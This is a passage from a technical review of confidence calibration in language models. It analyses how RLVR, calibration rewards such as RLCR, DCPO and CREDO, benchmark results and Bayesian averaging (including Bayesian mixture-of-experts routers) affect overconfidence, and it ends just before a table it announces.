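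ECE fell in every case because accuracy rose while stated confidence stayed near its ceiling. These experiments show that RLVR by itself doesn't teach a model to state lower confidence when it is likely to be wrong. The Qwen3-8B used here had already been post-trained, so they don't test what RLVR would do to a calibrated base model.

### A forecast becomes a choice

A right-or-wrong reward can nevertheless make token probabilities overconfident, even on familiar problems. Suppose a model faces many problems that look alike to it. Method A gives the right answer to 60% of them and method B to the other 40%, and the model can't tell which method a problem needs. Log loss is lowest when the model gives A's answer a probability of 0.6. Under RLVR, choosing A with probability p earns an average reward of

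0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p,

which is highest at p = 1. The best policy always gives A's answer and is right 60% of the time, so its token probability is too high by 0.40. Under log loss, the probability is a forecast of the right answer. Under RLVR, it only determines which answer comes out, and the best choice is to output the likeliest answer every time, as greedy decoding does.

Averaging over many models wouldn't reduce overconfidence if they had all learned to choose A. The model could still state a confidence of 60%, but the reward doesn't favor doing so.

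### Does the reward force the model onto one solution?

Ma and colleagues explain the rise in confidence differently. They consider one question with a known set of correct solution paths, where a path is the full text of a solution. The average reward is the total probability of the correct paths:

J = Σ π(y), summed over correct y.

A policy with the highest possible J can spread its probability over several correct paths. If two paths are correct, a policy that gives each a probability of 0.5 earns a reward of 1, as does a policy that always uses the first. The paper states that any policy with the highest possible J puts all its probability on a single correct path, but its appendix concedes that any distribution over correct paths does equally well. The proof then considers only the corners of the set of possible policies, where one path has all the probability, although nothing in the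 objective requires training to end at a corner.

Something else must select the collapse, and the learning rule itself is a good candidate. If every path has its own logit, the gradient of J with respect to that logit is

π(y) · (R(y) − J),

where R(y) is 1 for a correct path and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose two correct paths have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 and a wrong path has 0.3. J is then 0.7, and the gradients are +0.15, +0.06 and −0.21. The likelier correct path gains faster only because it was likelier to begin with. If training follows these gradients until accuracy reaches 99%, the probabilities become 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The ratio between the two correct paths has grown from 2.5 to 10, although they always earned the same reward.

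A real network can't adjust each path separately, so this example shows only a tendency. A KL penalty would counteract that tendency. With the penalty, the formula for the best policy under preference training also applies here, and it keeps correct paths in their original ratio, so the two paths would end near 0.71 and 0.29. Ma and colleagues trained without this penalty.

Even a complete collapse onto one correct path doesn't make the model overconfident on the question it was trained on, because its confidence is 1 and it is always right. And if both paths lead to the same final answer, moving probability between them raises the probability of the text but not the share of samples that agree on the answer. This theory can explain overconfidence only if the certainty carries over to questions that the model gets wrong.

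### From training problems to similar ones

Ma and colleagues argue that confidence learned in training carries over to new questions, because logits vary continuously with the input while correctness can change abruptly. For example, there are 10 primes below 31 but 11 below 32. If a model has learned to give "10" nearly all the probability for the first question, and its logits change too little when the digit changes, it will do the same for the second question, where "10" is wrong.

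As with the one-unit ReLU network, larger logits make the model more confident in such mistakes. If the old answer's logit is still 3 higher than that of the new right answer, confidence in the old answer is 0.95, and tripling the logits raises it to 0.9999.

However, continuity guarantees high confidence only within some distance of a training problem. Because texts are discrete, that distance may be too small to include any other text. Continuity also applies to models trained with log loss and to averages of several models, so the argument isn't specific to reinforcement learning or determinism. High confidence is also correct where a nearby problem has the same right answer. Ma and colleagues didn't vary the distance between training and test problems, so this step of the argument remains plausible but untested.

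### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma and colleagues also derive a conflict between improving accuracy and improving calibration. The gradient of an objective is the direction of change in the weights that raises it fastest, and two objectives conflict if the inner product of their gradients is negative. For an overconfident model, they find that the inner product is

−(∂ℓ/∂c) · Cov(R, φ),

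where ℓ is the calibration loss, c is average confidence and φ is the confidence attached to each solution. The covariance is positive if right solutions tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, and the derivative is positive if the model is overconfident, so the product is negative. Calibration training lowers average confidence by shifting probability away from high-confidence solutions, but these are also the solutions most likely to be right.

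The derivation treats accuracy as a fixed target, even though accuracy depends on the same weights as confidence. Suppose half of a model's solutions are careful, with a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.80, and half are hasty, with a confidence of 0.75 and an accuracy of 0.40. Overall confidence is 0.85 and accuracy is 0.60, so the model is overconfident by 0.25. If the share of careful solutions rises to 60%, confidence rises to 0.87 and accuracy to 0.64, so the gap shrinks to 0.23. If a method still compared confidence with the old accuracy of 0.60, the gap would appear to grow to 0.27.

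With squared error as the loss, and accuracy a free to change, the inner product becomes

2(c − a) · Var(R) · (1 − d),

where d is average confidence in right solutions minus average confidence in wrong ones. Since d can't exceed 1, the product is never negative for an overconfident model. The conflict is therefore a feature of methods that hold the target fixed, not of accuracy and calibration in general.

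Mixing the two signals can still reduce accuracy and worsen calibration in practice. When Ma and colleagues stopped separating the signals in their method, average accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.258.

### Rewards for calibrated confidence and their cost

One way to make stated confidence count is to subtract a Brier score from the reward. RLCR, a method by Damani and colleagues, uses

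R = z − (c − z)²,

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the confidence the model states. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is p² − (c − p)². It is highest when c = p, and it then equals p², which increases with accuracy. At the optimum, then, the Brier term costs no accuracy. Any loss must come from the way the model learns.

Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, separately rewards the tokens of the solution for correctness and the tokens of the stated confidence for being close to a target. The target is the average of the answer's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of answers in the group that are right. If 6 of 8 answers are right, the target is 0.875 for the right answers and 0.375 for the wrong ones.

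This reward is flawed because it uses the absolute distance from the target, which isn't a proper scoring rule. If the model can't tell which of the eight answers are right, the best single value to state is the median target, 0.875, although only 75% are right. Ma and colleagues prove that their method leads to calibrated confidence, but the proof assumes a proper scoring rule.

All four groups tested at least one of these methods on Qwen3-8B. The table gives accuracy on mathematics, followed by the ECE of stated confidence.

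| Source | Right-or-wrong reward | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 57.4%, 0.37 | 56.5%, 0.14 | 60.8%, 0.13 |
| Fan and colleagues | 70.6%, 0.20 | 68.2%, 0.16 | 72.2%, 0.22 |
| Wang and colleagues | 64.2%, 0.32 | 65.3%, 0.14 | 64.7%, 0.12 |
| Lee and Lee | 66.6%, 0.32 | 66.0%, 0.16 | not tested |

RLCR lowered ECE in all four comparisons, while accuracy changed by between -2.4 and +1.2 percentage points. Accuracy can fall further elsewhere, as it did by 7.4 points for a Llama model that Lee and Lee tested. Asking a model to state its confidence also lowers accuracy slightly by itself. Ma and colleagues' model with the right-or-wrong reward reached 60.4% accuracy when it didn't have to state its confidence, 3.9 points above RLCR and about level with DCPO.

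Ma and colleagues report that DCPO cut ECE to 0.128, from 0.435 before any of this training. The right-or-wrong reward alone lowered it to 0.372. Wang and colleagues found a similar improvement, but Fan and colleagues found that DCPO calibrated the model no better than the right-or-wrong reward did. Their prompt required every model to analyse its own uncertainty before stating a confidence, which may have helped the simpler method.

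Wang and colleagues identify a problem with all these rewards. Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model produces, and before this training, three models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their answers. The gradient for each value is again proportional to its probability, so a model that states "0.60" once in a thousand answers will take a long time to learn that 0.60 would have been better than its usual 0.95. Wang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model to use the whole range of confidence values before starting reinforcement learning. With RLCR, this lowered ECE from 0.14 to 0.09 and raised accuracy from 65.3% to 67.2%.

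In September 2026, Fan and colleagues removed the sampled number altogether. Their method, CREDO, adds two special tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low, and calculates

c = σ(z_high − z_low)

from their logits. This value can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. It is also differentiable, meaning that training can calculate exactly how each weight affects it and adjust the weights directly to reduce the squared error. With a sampled number, training receives only a score for whichever value the model happened to produce.

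In one training run on mathematics, CREDO reached an accuracy of 75.3% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 71.7% and 0.174 for the right-or-wrong reward. Most of the accuracy gain came from another part of the method, which gives more weight to answers whose correctness doesn't match the model's confidence. Without that part, accuracy was 72.1%.

A simpler design came close on calibration. Fan and colleagues trained a model with the right-or-wrong reward and added a small separate output to predict whether each answer was right. On mathematics, its ECE was 0.106 and its accuracy was 70.2%, but on code its ECE was 0.125, compared with 0.052 for CREDO. Lee and Lee also tested an external estimator trained to judge the finished model's answers. The estimator doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't lower accuracy, but its ECE for Qwen3-8B was 0.20, compared with 0.16 for RLCR.

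## How overconfident are language models on hard and unfamiliar questions?

Most of the training experiments above used small open models and mathematics problems. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 widely used models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They registered their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick convenient results afterwards. The models answered questions from six sets and stated how likely each answer was to be right. Their average confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%, so they were overconfident by 9 percentage points.

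That average depends on the mix of questions. The table shows the results for each set, averaged over the 11 models.

| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions | 96% | 91% |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension | 94% | 82% |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles | 59% | 84% |
| LifeEval | Estimating age at death | 53% | 61% |
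| HaluEval | Judging a supplied answer | 52% | 69% |

Weighted by the number of questions in each set, these figures average 72% accuracy and 81% confidence. Both are lower than the headline figures, perhaps because HaluEval was counted differently in those, but confidence still exceeds accuracy by 9 points.

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the other four. On the logic puzzles, only the models that did poorly were greatly overconfident. Four models solved 95% to 97% of the puzzles, with an average confidence of 94%. The other seven solved 29% to 45%, but their average confidence was 78%.

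On HaluEval, the models instead judged answers that Michael and colleagues supplied, about half of which were deliberately false. The prompt presented each answer as the model's own, a framing that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found to raise confidence. Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence in these answers was 96%, while o3's was 54%, close to the share that were true.

### Predicting age at death

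Michael and colleagues created LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping the task the same. A typical question describes a person of a given sex who has lived to at least 25. The model predicts the person's age at death, then gives the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

The true probability comes from official US life tables. For a prediction of k and a radius of r years, it is

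p = Σ Sᵢ qᵢ, summed over ages i from k − r to k + r,

where Sᵢ is the chance of surviving to age i and qᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches that age dies at it. If 3% of the group die at each of the ages 80, 81 and 82, a prediction of 81 has a 9% chance of being within one year.

With a radius of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. With a radius of 20 years, they were underconfident, with an average confidence of 80.5% and a true probability of 92.0%. The predictions themselves were nearly as good as possible, with an average probability of 53.4%, compared with 56.8% for the best possible answers.

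The five models marketed as reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models. Michael and colleagues also measured how much overconfidence rose with difficulty, using a coefficient that is 1 when confidence doesn't respond to difficulty and 0 when it responds fully. The coefficient averaged 0.17 for reasoning models and 0.73 for chat models. It was 0.053 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3, whose average confidence was about 80%.

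Part of this advantage may come from memory. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check the written reasoning for signs that a model had recalled specific figures from the life tables. It found strong evidence in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 50% of those from o3, but in none from GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 3. Claude Sonnet 3.7's results are the best evidence that memory isn't the whole explanation. Only one of its responses showed strong evidence of recall, and its ECE on the 692 responses with no such evidence was 0.037.

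LifeEval therefore tests difficulty rather than unfamiliarity. Nobody can predict a stranger's age at death to within a year, so the uncertainty is almost entirely aleatoric, and the check suggests that several models had seen the tables in training. Michael and colleagues consider it even more likely that the answers to other datasets, such as SciQ, were in the training data. Models can be badly overconfident on hard questions about familiar material.

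### How noise alone makes hard questions look overconfident

Psychologists described the same pattern in people in the 1970s and called it the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. As questions get harder, confidence falls less than accuracy because it only partly tracks difficulty.

Even a perfectly calibrated model can show this effect. Suppose half of the questions are easy, with an accuracy of 0.90, and half are hard, with an accuracy of 0.40. The model can't see which kind it has, but an internal signal identifies the kind correctly 80% of the time. When the signal indicates "easy", the model is right on

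0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.80

of the questions, and when it indicates "hard", the model is right on 0.50. If the model states 0.80 and 0.50 accordingly, its ECE is zero. Now sort the questions by their real difficulty. On the hard ones, average confidence is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.56, so the model is overconfident by 0.16. On the easy ones it is underconfident by 0.16.

In general, let a be the chance of a right answer on a question and c the model's confidence. If the model is calibrated, the average of a among answers with confidence c is c. The covariance of a and c then equals the variance of c, and the line that best predicts confidence from accuracy has the slope

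b = Var(c) / Var(a).

When accuracy a falls by one point, confidence c falls by b points, and overconfidence grows by the remaining 1 − b. Unless c determines a exactly, a varies more than c, so b is less than 1. In the example, b is 0.36.

This model has an ECE of 0.16 on hard questions alone, although it has no calibration error on the full mixture. The overconfidence matters to anyone who mostly asks hard questions, but it shows only that the model fails to recognise which questions are hard.

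Each LifeEval question states the radius, so a model that used this information properly would be calibrated at every radius. The results on LifeEval therefore show a real error that this kind of noise doesn't explain. Michael and colleagues conclude that the models' confidence changed too little with difficulty.

### Separating difficulty from unfamiliarity

Unfamiliar questions are usually harder, so the hard-easy effect predicts overconfidence on them even if unfamiliarity has no effect of its own. A test of the determinism thesis should therefore compare questions on which the model is equally accurate. Suppose it answers 60% correctly both on hard questions about a familiar subject and on easy questions about an unfamiliar one. If its average confidence is 70% on the first set and 85% on the second, difficulty can't account for the extra 15 percentage points.

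The matching must not use the answers being tested. If researchers kept only the questions that a calibrated model got wrong, its accuracy on them would be zero while its average confidence might be 0.60, so it would look overconfident on any subject. Researchers could instead match topics by accuracy on one batch of questions, then measure confidence and accuracy on a fresh batch.

Human judgement is also a poor guide to how hard a question is for a model. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collected 544 prompts that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to answer closely related variants correctly every time.

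Researchers would also have to show that one set of questions is unfamiliar to the model, either by searching open training data or by inventing the material. LifeEval could be adapted for this by putting a life table in the prompt, either for Americans or for an invented animal with the same death rates. The true probabilities would be identical, so any difference in overconfidence would come from the unfamiliar setting.

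### Newer models are sometimes underconfident

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 newer models on 200 multiple-choice questions that they wrote themselves and kept private. There are 50 questions of each type: spatial reasoning, precise calculation, recalling a particular word from a well-known text, and "unknowable" facts, such as the colour of a kiosk on a street corner in Madrid on a given day. The models stated a probability for each answer and took the test three times.

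The table includes the Brier score that each would have had by always stating its own average accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score at constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.07 | 0.103 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.09 | 0.103 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 77% | 0.07 | 0.117 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 0.20 | 0.213 | 0.21 |
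| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% | 0.17 | 0.251 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.34 | 0.367 | 0.25 |
| Human volunteer | 71% | 0.05 | 0.105 | 0.21 |

The best models did about as well as the volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is one of the newer models in the test, but its confidence estimates were much worse than if it had given the same estimate for every question.

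ffrench-Constant and colleagues use a different baseline, the score of 0.1875 for guessing at random with 25% confidence, and five models did worse than that. This is too harsh on models that are right fairly often. A model that is right 67% of the time and always states 67% is calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.22. Claude Opus 4.1, with an accuracy of 67% and a score of 0.191, counts as worse than random guessing even though its confidence was informative.

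The unknowable questions come closest to being outside the training data. They ask for facts that nobody could determine without direct access to the object or event, though no training data was searched to confirm that the facts were absent. On these questions, the models tended to state 25% confidence and were right more often than that. Even Flash-Lite, which was severely overconfident on spatial reasoning and word recall, was slightly underconfident on them. The recall questions use famous texts that its training data probably included, so its overconfidence was worse on the more familiar material.

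This is evidence that models are not always most confident where they know least, but it is a special case because an answer about a kiosk in Madrid is easy to recognise as a guess, and the prompt defined a confidence of 25 as guessing. With 50 questions per type, the measured accuracy also has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

The same models look very different on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from dozens of subjects. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard reports accuracy alongside a root-mean-square calibration error, based on stated confidence:

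√(Σₘ (nₘ / n) · (accₘ − confₘ)²).

Root-mean-square calibration error squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so it gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. It is never smaller than ECE, so adding it to accuracy also gives an upper limit on average confidence. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists results from February 2026.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Average confidence, at most |
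|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46% | 50 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34% | 46 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 32% | 49 | 81% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24% | 67 | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6% | 83 | 89% |

Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on ConfidenceBench, with an ECE of only 0.07. The calibration error of 46 here is almost certainly mostly due to overconfidence.

When *Humanity's Last Exam* first appeared, models had accuracies below 10% and calibration errors above 80. In August 2025, the best accuracy Scale AI listed for the exam was 25.3%, with a calibration error of 50. By November 2026, the best accuracy was 54.8%, with an error of 39. Higher accuracy alone could explain much of the fall in calibration error, because a model that was always 100% certain would have an error of 90 at 10% accuracy and 45 at 55%.

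The next two entries in November are more informative because their accuracies were almost equal, at 46.5% and 46.4%, but their calibration errors were 20 and 51. The first model's average confidence can't have exceeded 67%, so it must have been much less confident than a model that reports near-certainty on almost every question. Difficulty doesn't explain the difference in calibration error, since both models were tested on the same questions.

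The way the exam was built also raises the calibration errors. The organisers accepted a question for review only if several leading models failed to answer it correctly. Suppose a calibrated model answers 1,000 questions at 80% confidence and gets 200 wrong. If the organisers keep only those 200, its accuracy on the exam is zero and it is overconfident by 80 percentage points. Later models weren't used to filter the questions, but the selection also raises their calibration errors if they tend to make the same mistakes.

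Like grading mistakes, errors in the answer key inflate measured overconfidence. A July 2025 investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse suggested around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. The benchmark's organisers partly replicated this finding and have since released a revised version. That version also replaces some easy questions with harder ones, which would raise calibration error again if the models' confidence didn't fall.

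The exam's questions are hard, but we can only assume they are unfamiliar. The organisers removed questions whose answers were easy to find on the web, but they published the rest, so newer models may have seen them in training. They also kept a private set to check for this, but the leaderboard doesn't report results on it.

### Why a guessing rate isn't a calibration error

Another recent figure measures how often a model answers when it should have declined. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, calculates it on a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience:

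guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined).

*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives a "hallucination rate" of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

The formula contains no confidence values, so it can't show whether a model is calibrated. Suppose two models each get 60 of 100 questions right. Model A gets 24 wrong and declines 16, so its guessing rate is 60%. If it states 71% confidence in each of its 84 answers, it is calibrated, since 60 of the 84 are right. Model B gets 4 wrong and declines 36, so its guessing rate is 10%. If it states 100% confidence in each of its 64 answers, it is overconfident by about 6 points, since only 94% of them are right.

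The rate also does not measure how much a model knows. A model that answers 95 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the other 5 has a rate of 100%, while one that declines every question has a rate of zero. The large differences between the recent models show that developers made different choices about when a model should decline. These differences matter to users who see an answer without a confidence score, but they are not evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is more overconfident than Gemini 4 Argon.

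### Does calibration survive a change of task?

*CALIBER* trained models to state calibrated confidence on mathematics questions and also measured their calibration on other kinds of question. A CALIBER model states its confidence twice, before reasoning and after answering. Training compares the first confidence with the share of the model's sampled answers that are correct, and the second with whether that particular answer is correct. The table shows the ECE of the second confidence for CALIBER models and for models trained with only a right-or-wrong reward. Accuracy is that of the CALIBER model.

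| Test set | 7B: accuracy | 7B: right-or-wrong | 7B: CALIBER | 30B: accuracy | 30B: right-or-wrong | 30B: CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 78% | 0.211 | 0.028 | 82% | 0.162 | 0.022 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 38% | 0.609 | 0.093 | 58% | 0.400 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 63% | 0.317 | 0.082 | 57% | 0.418 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA (hard facts) | 5% | 0.789 | 0.296 | 5% | 0.942 | 0.399 |

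With the right-or-wrong reward, the 30B model's accuracy and ECE add up to about 99% on all four sets, so its stated confidence was probably about 99% throughout. Its ECE rose from 0.162 to 0.942 because its accuracy fell while its confidence stayed the same. This is an extreme form of the hard-easy effect rather than a failure specific to distribution shift.

CALIBER's confidence did differ between the two question sets. By the same calculation, the 30B model's average confidence was at most 84% on mathematics and 45% on SimpleQA. Its confidence on SimpleQA was still far too high, since it answered only 5% of those questions correctly.

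The 30B model got 58% of questions right on GPQA and 57% on TriviaQA, so accuracy can't explain why its ECE was 0.025 on GPQA and 0.111 on TriviaQA. A plausible reason is that science problems are more like the mathematics used in training than trivia is, since both require reasoning. But GPQA is also multiple choice and has only 198 questions, so format and chance may have contributed.

The confidence training used only mathematics problems, so these questions lie outside its data. Nobody showed that they also lie outside the models' pretraining data, and much of the trivia is probably in it.

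*LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) offers an explanation for this partial transfer. It trained 10 open models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a factual question right. On questions close to the training data, their confidence tracked accuracy. In other domains, it tracked how consistently they gave the same answer, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time would be confident in it. The ability to track consistency appeared early in training and carried over to other datasets, while the ability to track accuracy came later and was limited to questions close to the training data.

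### Calibrating with agreement between answers

Consistency can still be used to correct a model's confidence without knowing any right answers. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) sample two answers to each calibration question and record whether the two answers match. They then fit a rising step function that maps a confidence score to the share of pairs that match. After this fitting, the method needs only one sampled answer for each new question.

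The table shows average ECE for nine reasoning models, with calibration questions from either the same dataset as the test questions or a different one.

| Confidence score | Mathematics, same | Mathematics, different | Question answering, same | Question answering, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, uncorrected | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 |
| Token probability, corrected | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
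| Score learned from hidden vectors, corrected | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 |

Each dataset served as a test set in both conditions, so average difficulty stayed the same, as the nearly constant results for uncorrected token probabilities confirm. The increase in the other rows therefore comes from the mismatch between calibration and test questions. In mathematics, this mismatch made corrected token probabilities worse than uncorrected ones. The learned score was still better calibrated than uncorrected token probabilities when the calibration and test questions were mathematics problems in different groups of languages, with an ECE of 0.076 compared with 0.135.

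Agreement between a model's sampled answers can't reveal an error that the model makes consistently. Zollo and colleagues guarantee calibration only to agreement, not to correctness, and even that guarantee doesn't hold under distribution shift. Agreement is still a fairly strong signal. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 uncertainty methods, and two based on agreement did best overall, although the results depended on the task and on whether the model reasoned first.

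### A temperature fitted on the wrong data

Jin and colleagues ran a similar comparison for temperature scaling. They tested four preference-trained models on a mixture of public multiple-choice benchmarks, fitting the temperature either on questions from the same mixture or on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers. They compared this with their own method, CALM, which fine-tunes the model and adjusts a separate temperature-like setting for each token to make predictions on held-out inputs less concentrated. The figures are ECE values.

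| Model | Uncorrected | Temperature from same mixture | Temperature from Alpaca | CALM trained on Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 | 0.105 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.088 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 | 0.082 |

For the Llama model, changing the data used to fit the temperature raised ECE from 0.022 to 0.251, while accuracy stayed at 66.8%. Averaged over the four models, a temperature fitted on Alpaca gave an ECE of 0.17, the same as no correction. CALM's average ECE was 0.08, but it lowered Mistral's accuracy from 59.8% to 51.6%. Its results for Llama and Mistral also varied noticeably between training runs.

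Jin and colleagues found that CALM was much better calibrated after training on Alpaca, which was out of domain, than after training on the same mixture as the test questions. After training on that mixture, its ECE was 0.175 for Llama and 0.253 for Mistral.

As in Zollo and colleagues' tests, the shift here is between the data used for the correction and the test questions. The benchmarks are public and may well have been in the models' pretraining data, but neither team checked. These comparisons hold difficulty fixed and show that a correction can fail on new data, but they don't measure how a model's own confidence changes on unfamiliar questions.

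## Is the single fixed model to blame, and does averaging over many cure it?

Instead of relying on the single set of weights that training returns, a Bayesian method averages the predictions of all the plausible sets. If θ is a full set of weights and D is the training data, the averaged probability of answer y to input x is

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ.

The last factor, the posterior, is the plausibility of each set of weights given the data. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate the posterior, draw a few sets of weights from that approximation and average their output probabilities.

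### Averaging works through disagreement

Suppose two equally plausible sets of weights give logits of +4 and −4 for "yes" on a new yes-or-no question. One is 98% confident in "yes" and the other is 98% confident in "no", so averaging their probabilities gives 50% for each answer.

The earlier definition of mutual information also splits the entropy of an averaged prediction into two parts:

entropy of the average = average of the entropies + mutual information.

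The average of the entropies is the aleatoric part, and the mutual information is the epistemic part. In the example, the total is 0.69, of which 0.09 is aleatoric and 0.60 is epistemic. If both sets had given a logit of 0, as they should for a coin toss, the total would still be 0.69, but all of it would be aleatoric.

If both sets had given +4, the average would still be 98%, whether or not "yes" was right. Averaging can't correct a mistake that all the plausible models share.

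The top probability of an averaged prediction is never higher than the average of the members' top probabilities, so averaging lowers confidence or leaves it unchanged. This helps if the members are overconfident. If they are already calibrated, the average tends to be underconfident, because its accuracy usually doesn't fall along with its confidence. Raising the temperature also lowers confidence, but it doesn't take the members' disagreement into account. Averaging is worth the extra computation if it lowers confidence mainly on inputs that the training data covers poorly.

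### A limit on confidence far from the data

The one-unit ReLU network from earlier shows what averaging can do far from the training data. Its logit for class A was 2 · max(0, x) and its logit for class B was 1, so its confidence in A reached 0.9999 at x = 5. Now replace the fixed weight of 2 with a bell curve of plausible weights, centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 1. For positive x, the gap between the logits is

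wx − 1,

where w is the uncertain weight. As x grows, the average gap grows in proportion to it, but so does the spread of plausible gaps. Averaged confidence is 0.95 at x = 5 and 0.97 at x = 10, and it approaches 0.977, the probability that w is positive. It never approaches 1, no matter how far the input moves.

However, the limit depends on how uncertain the weight is. If its standard deviation is 0.5, the averaged confidence approaches 0.99997, which is hardly an improvement on complete certainty.

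### More data narrows the posterior

A larger training set usually makes the posterior narrower. Li and colleagues, who criticise OOD detection in general, base their objection to Bayesian methods on this. They argue that with unlimited familiar data, the posterior collapses to a single point and epistemic uncertainty disappears, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. They conclude that epistemic uncertainty can't measure whether an input is unfamiliar.

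They illustrated this with an image network that classified aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. They kept all but the last layer fixed and, following Kristiadi and colleagues (2020), used a bell-shaped posterior for that layer's weights. As they added training data, the posterior contracted and OOD detection got worse, approaching that of the single best-fitting model. Averaging lost its advantage but didn't become worse than using one model.

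The argument is too strong as a general claim, because data narrow the posterior only where they contain relevant information. In the approximation that Li and colleagues used, called the Laplace approximation, the posterior variance along one direction of the weights is roughly

1 / (λ + nf),

where n is the number of examples, f is how strongly a typical example constrains that direction and λ is the strength of the prior, meaning what the method assumes before it has any data. With λ = 1 and f = 0.1, the variance is 0.5 after 10 examples and about 0.01 after 1,000. If f = 0, it stays at 1 however many examples there are.

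For instance, a classifier might learn from photographs in which cows always stand on grass and camels on sand. One set of weights could rely on the animal and another on the background, and both would fit any number of such photographs. They would disagree about a cow on a beach, so averaging their predictions would give an uncertain answer even with unlimited training data of this kind. But a method that samples weights near only one of these solutions would miss the disagreement. The objection therefore applies more to common approximations than to the exact Bayesian average.

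### Replacing a fixed choice of experts

Li and Wicker, whose claim about determinism is being tested here, apply Bayesian methods only to the router, the part of a mixture-of-experts layer that picks a few experts for each token. The router computes a logit for every expert, converts the logits to probabilities with a softmax and selects the K experts with the highest probabilities. The layer's output is the sum of those experts' outputs, each multiplied by that expert's probability. Granite, the smallest of their three models, has 40 experts per layer and uses 8 for each token.

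The hard cut-off makes this choice fragile. If the eighth and ninth experts have logits of 2.01 and 2.00, a tiny change in the input can swap them. Li and Wicker measured this by adding noise to the vectors entering a layer and comparing the experts chosen before and after. They divided the number of experts in both selections by the number in either. At the strongest noise level in their main test, this ratio averaged 0.42 for Granite's standard router, or roughly five of the eight experts unchanged.

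Their first replacement, the Gaussian router, adds random noise to the routing logits:

logits = l + δ(u) + L(u)ε.

Here u is the token's vector, l contains the original logits and ε is a list of random numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. A small network calculates the correction δ and the matrix L, which determines how much each expert's logit varies and which logits vary together. The router draws 35 sets of logits, averages their softmax probabilities and then picks the top K experts as usual.

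Training minimises

−log p(correct answer) + (β/2) · (tr Σ + ‖δ‖² − N − log det Σ),

where Σ = LLᵀ is the covariance of the noise, N is the number of experts and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when δ is zero and every logit has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The router therefore keeps about that much noise unless the training answers favour something else. Both terms cover only training inputs, so nothing directly trains the noise to be larger on unfamiliar ones.

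The other replacement, the temperature router, predicts a temperature T for each token and divides the routing logits by it. It then draws K different experts at random, favouring those with higher logits. Training includes a penalty of −β log T, which favours higher temperatures and so makes the draw more random. As T approaches zero, the temperature router behaves like the standard one.

Li and Wicker fine-tuned each model in the ordinary way, then froze it and trained only the new routing networks, in the ten layers where the choice of experts was most fragile. The table compares Granite's standard router with the Gaussian router. The last column is one minus the original accuracy, which is the most that overconfidence could have contributed to the original ECE.

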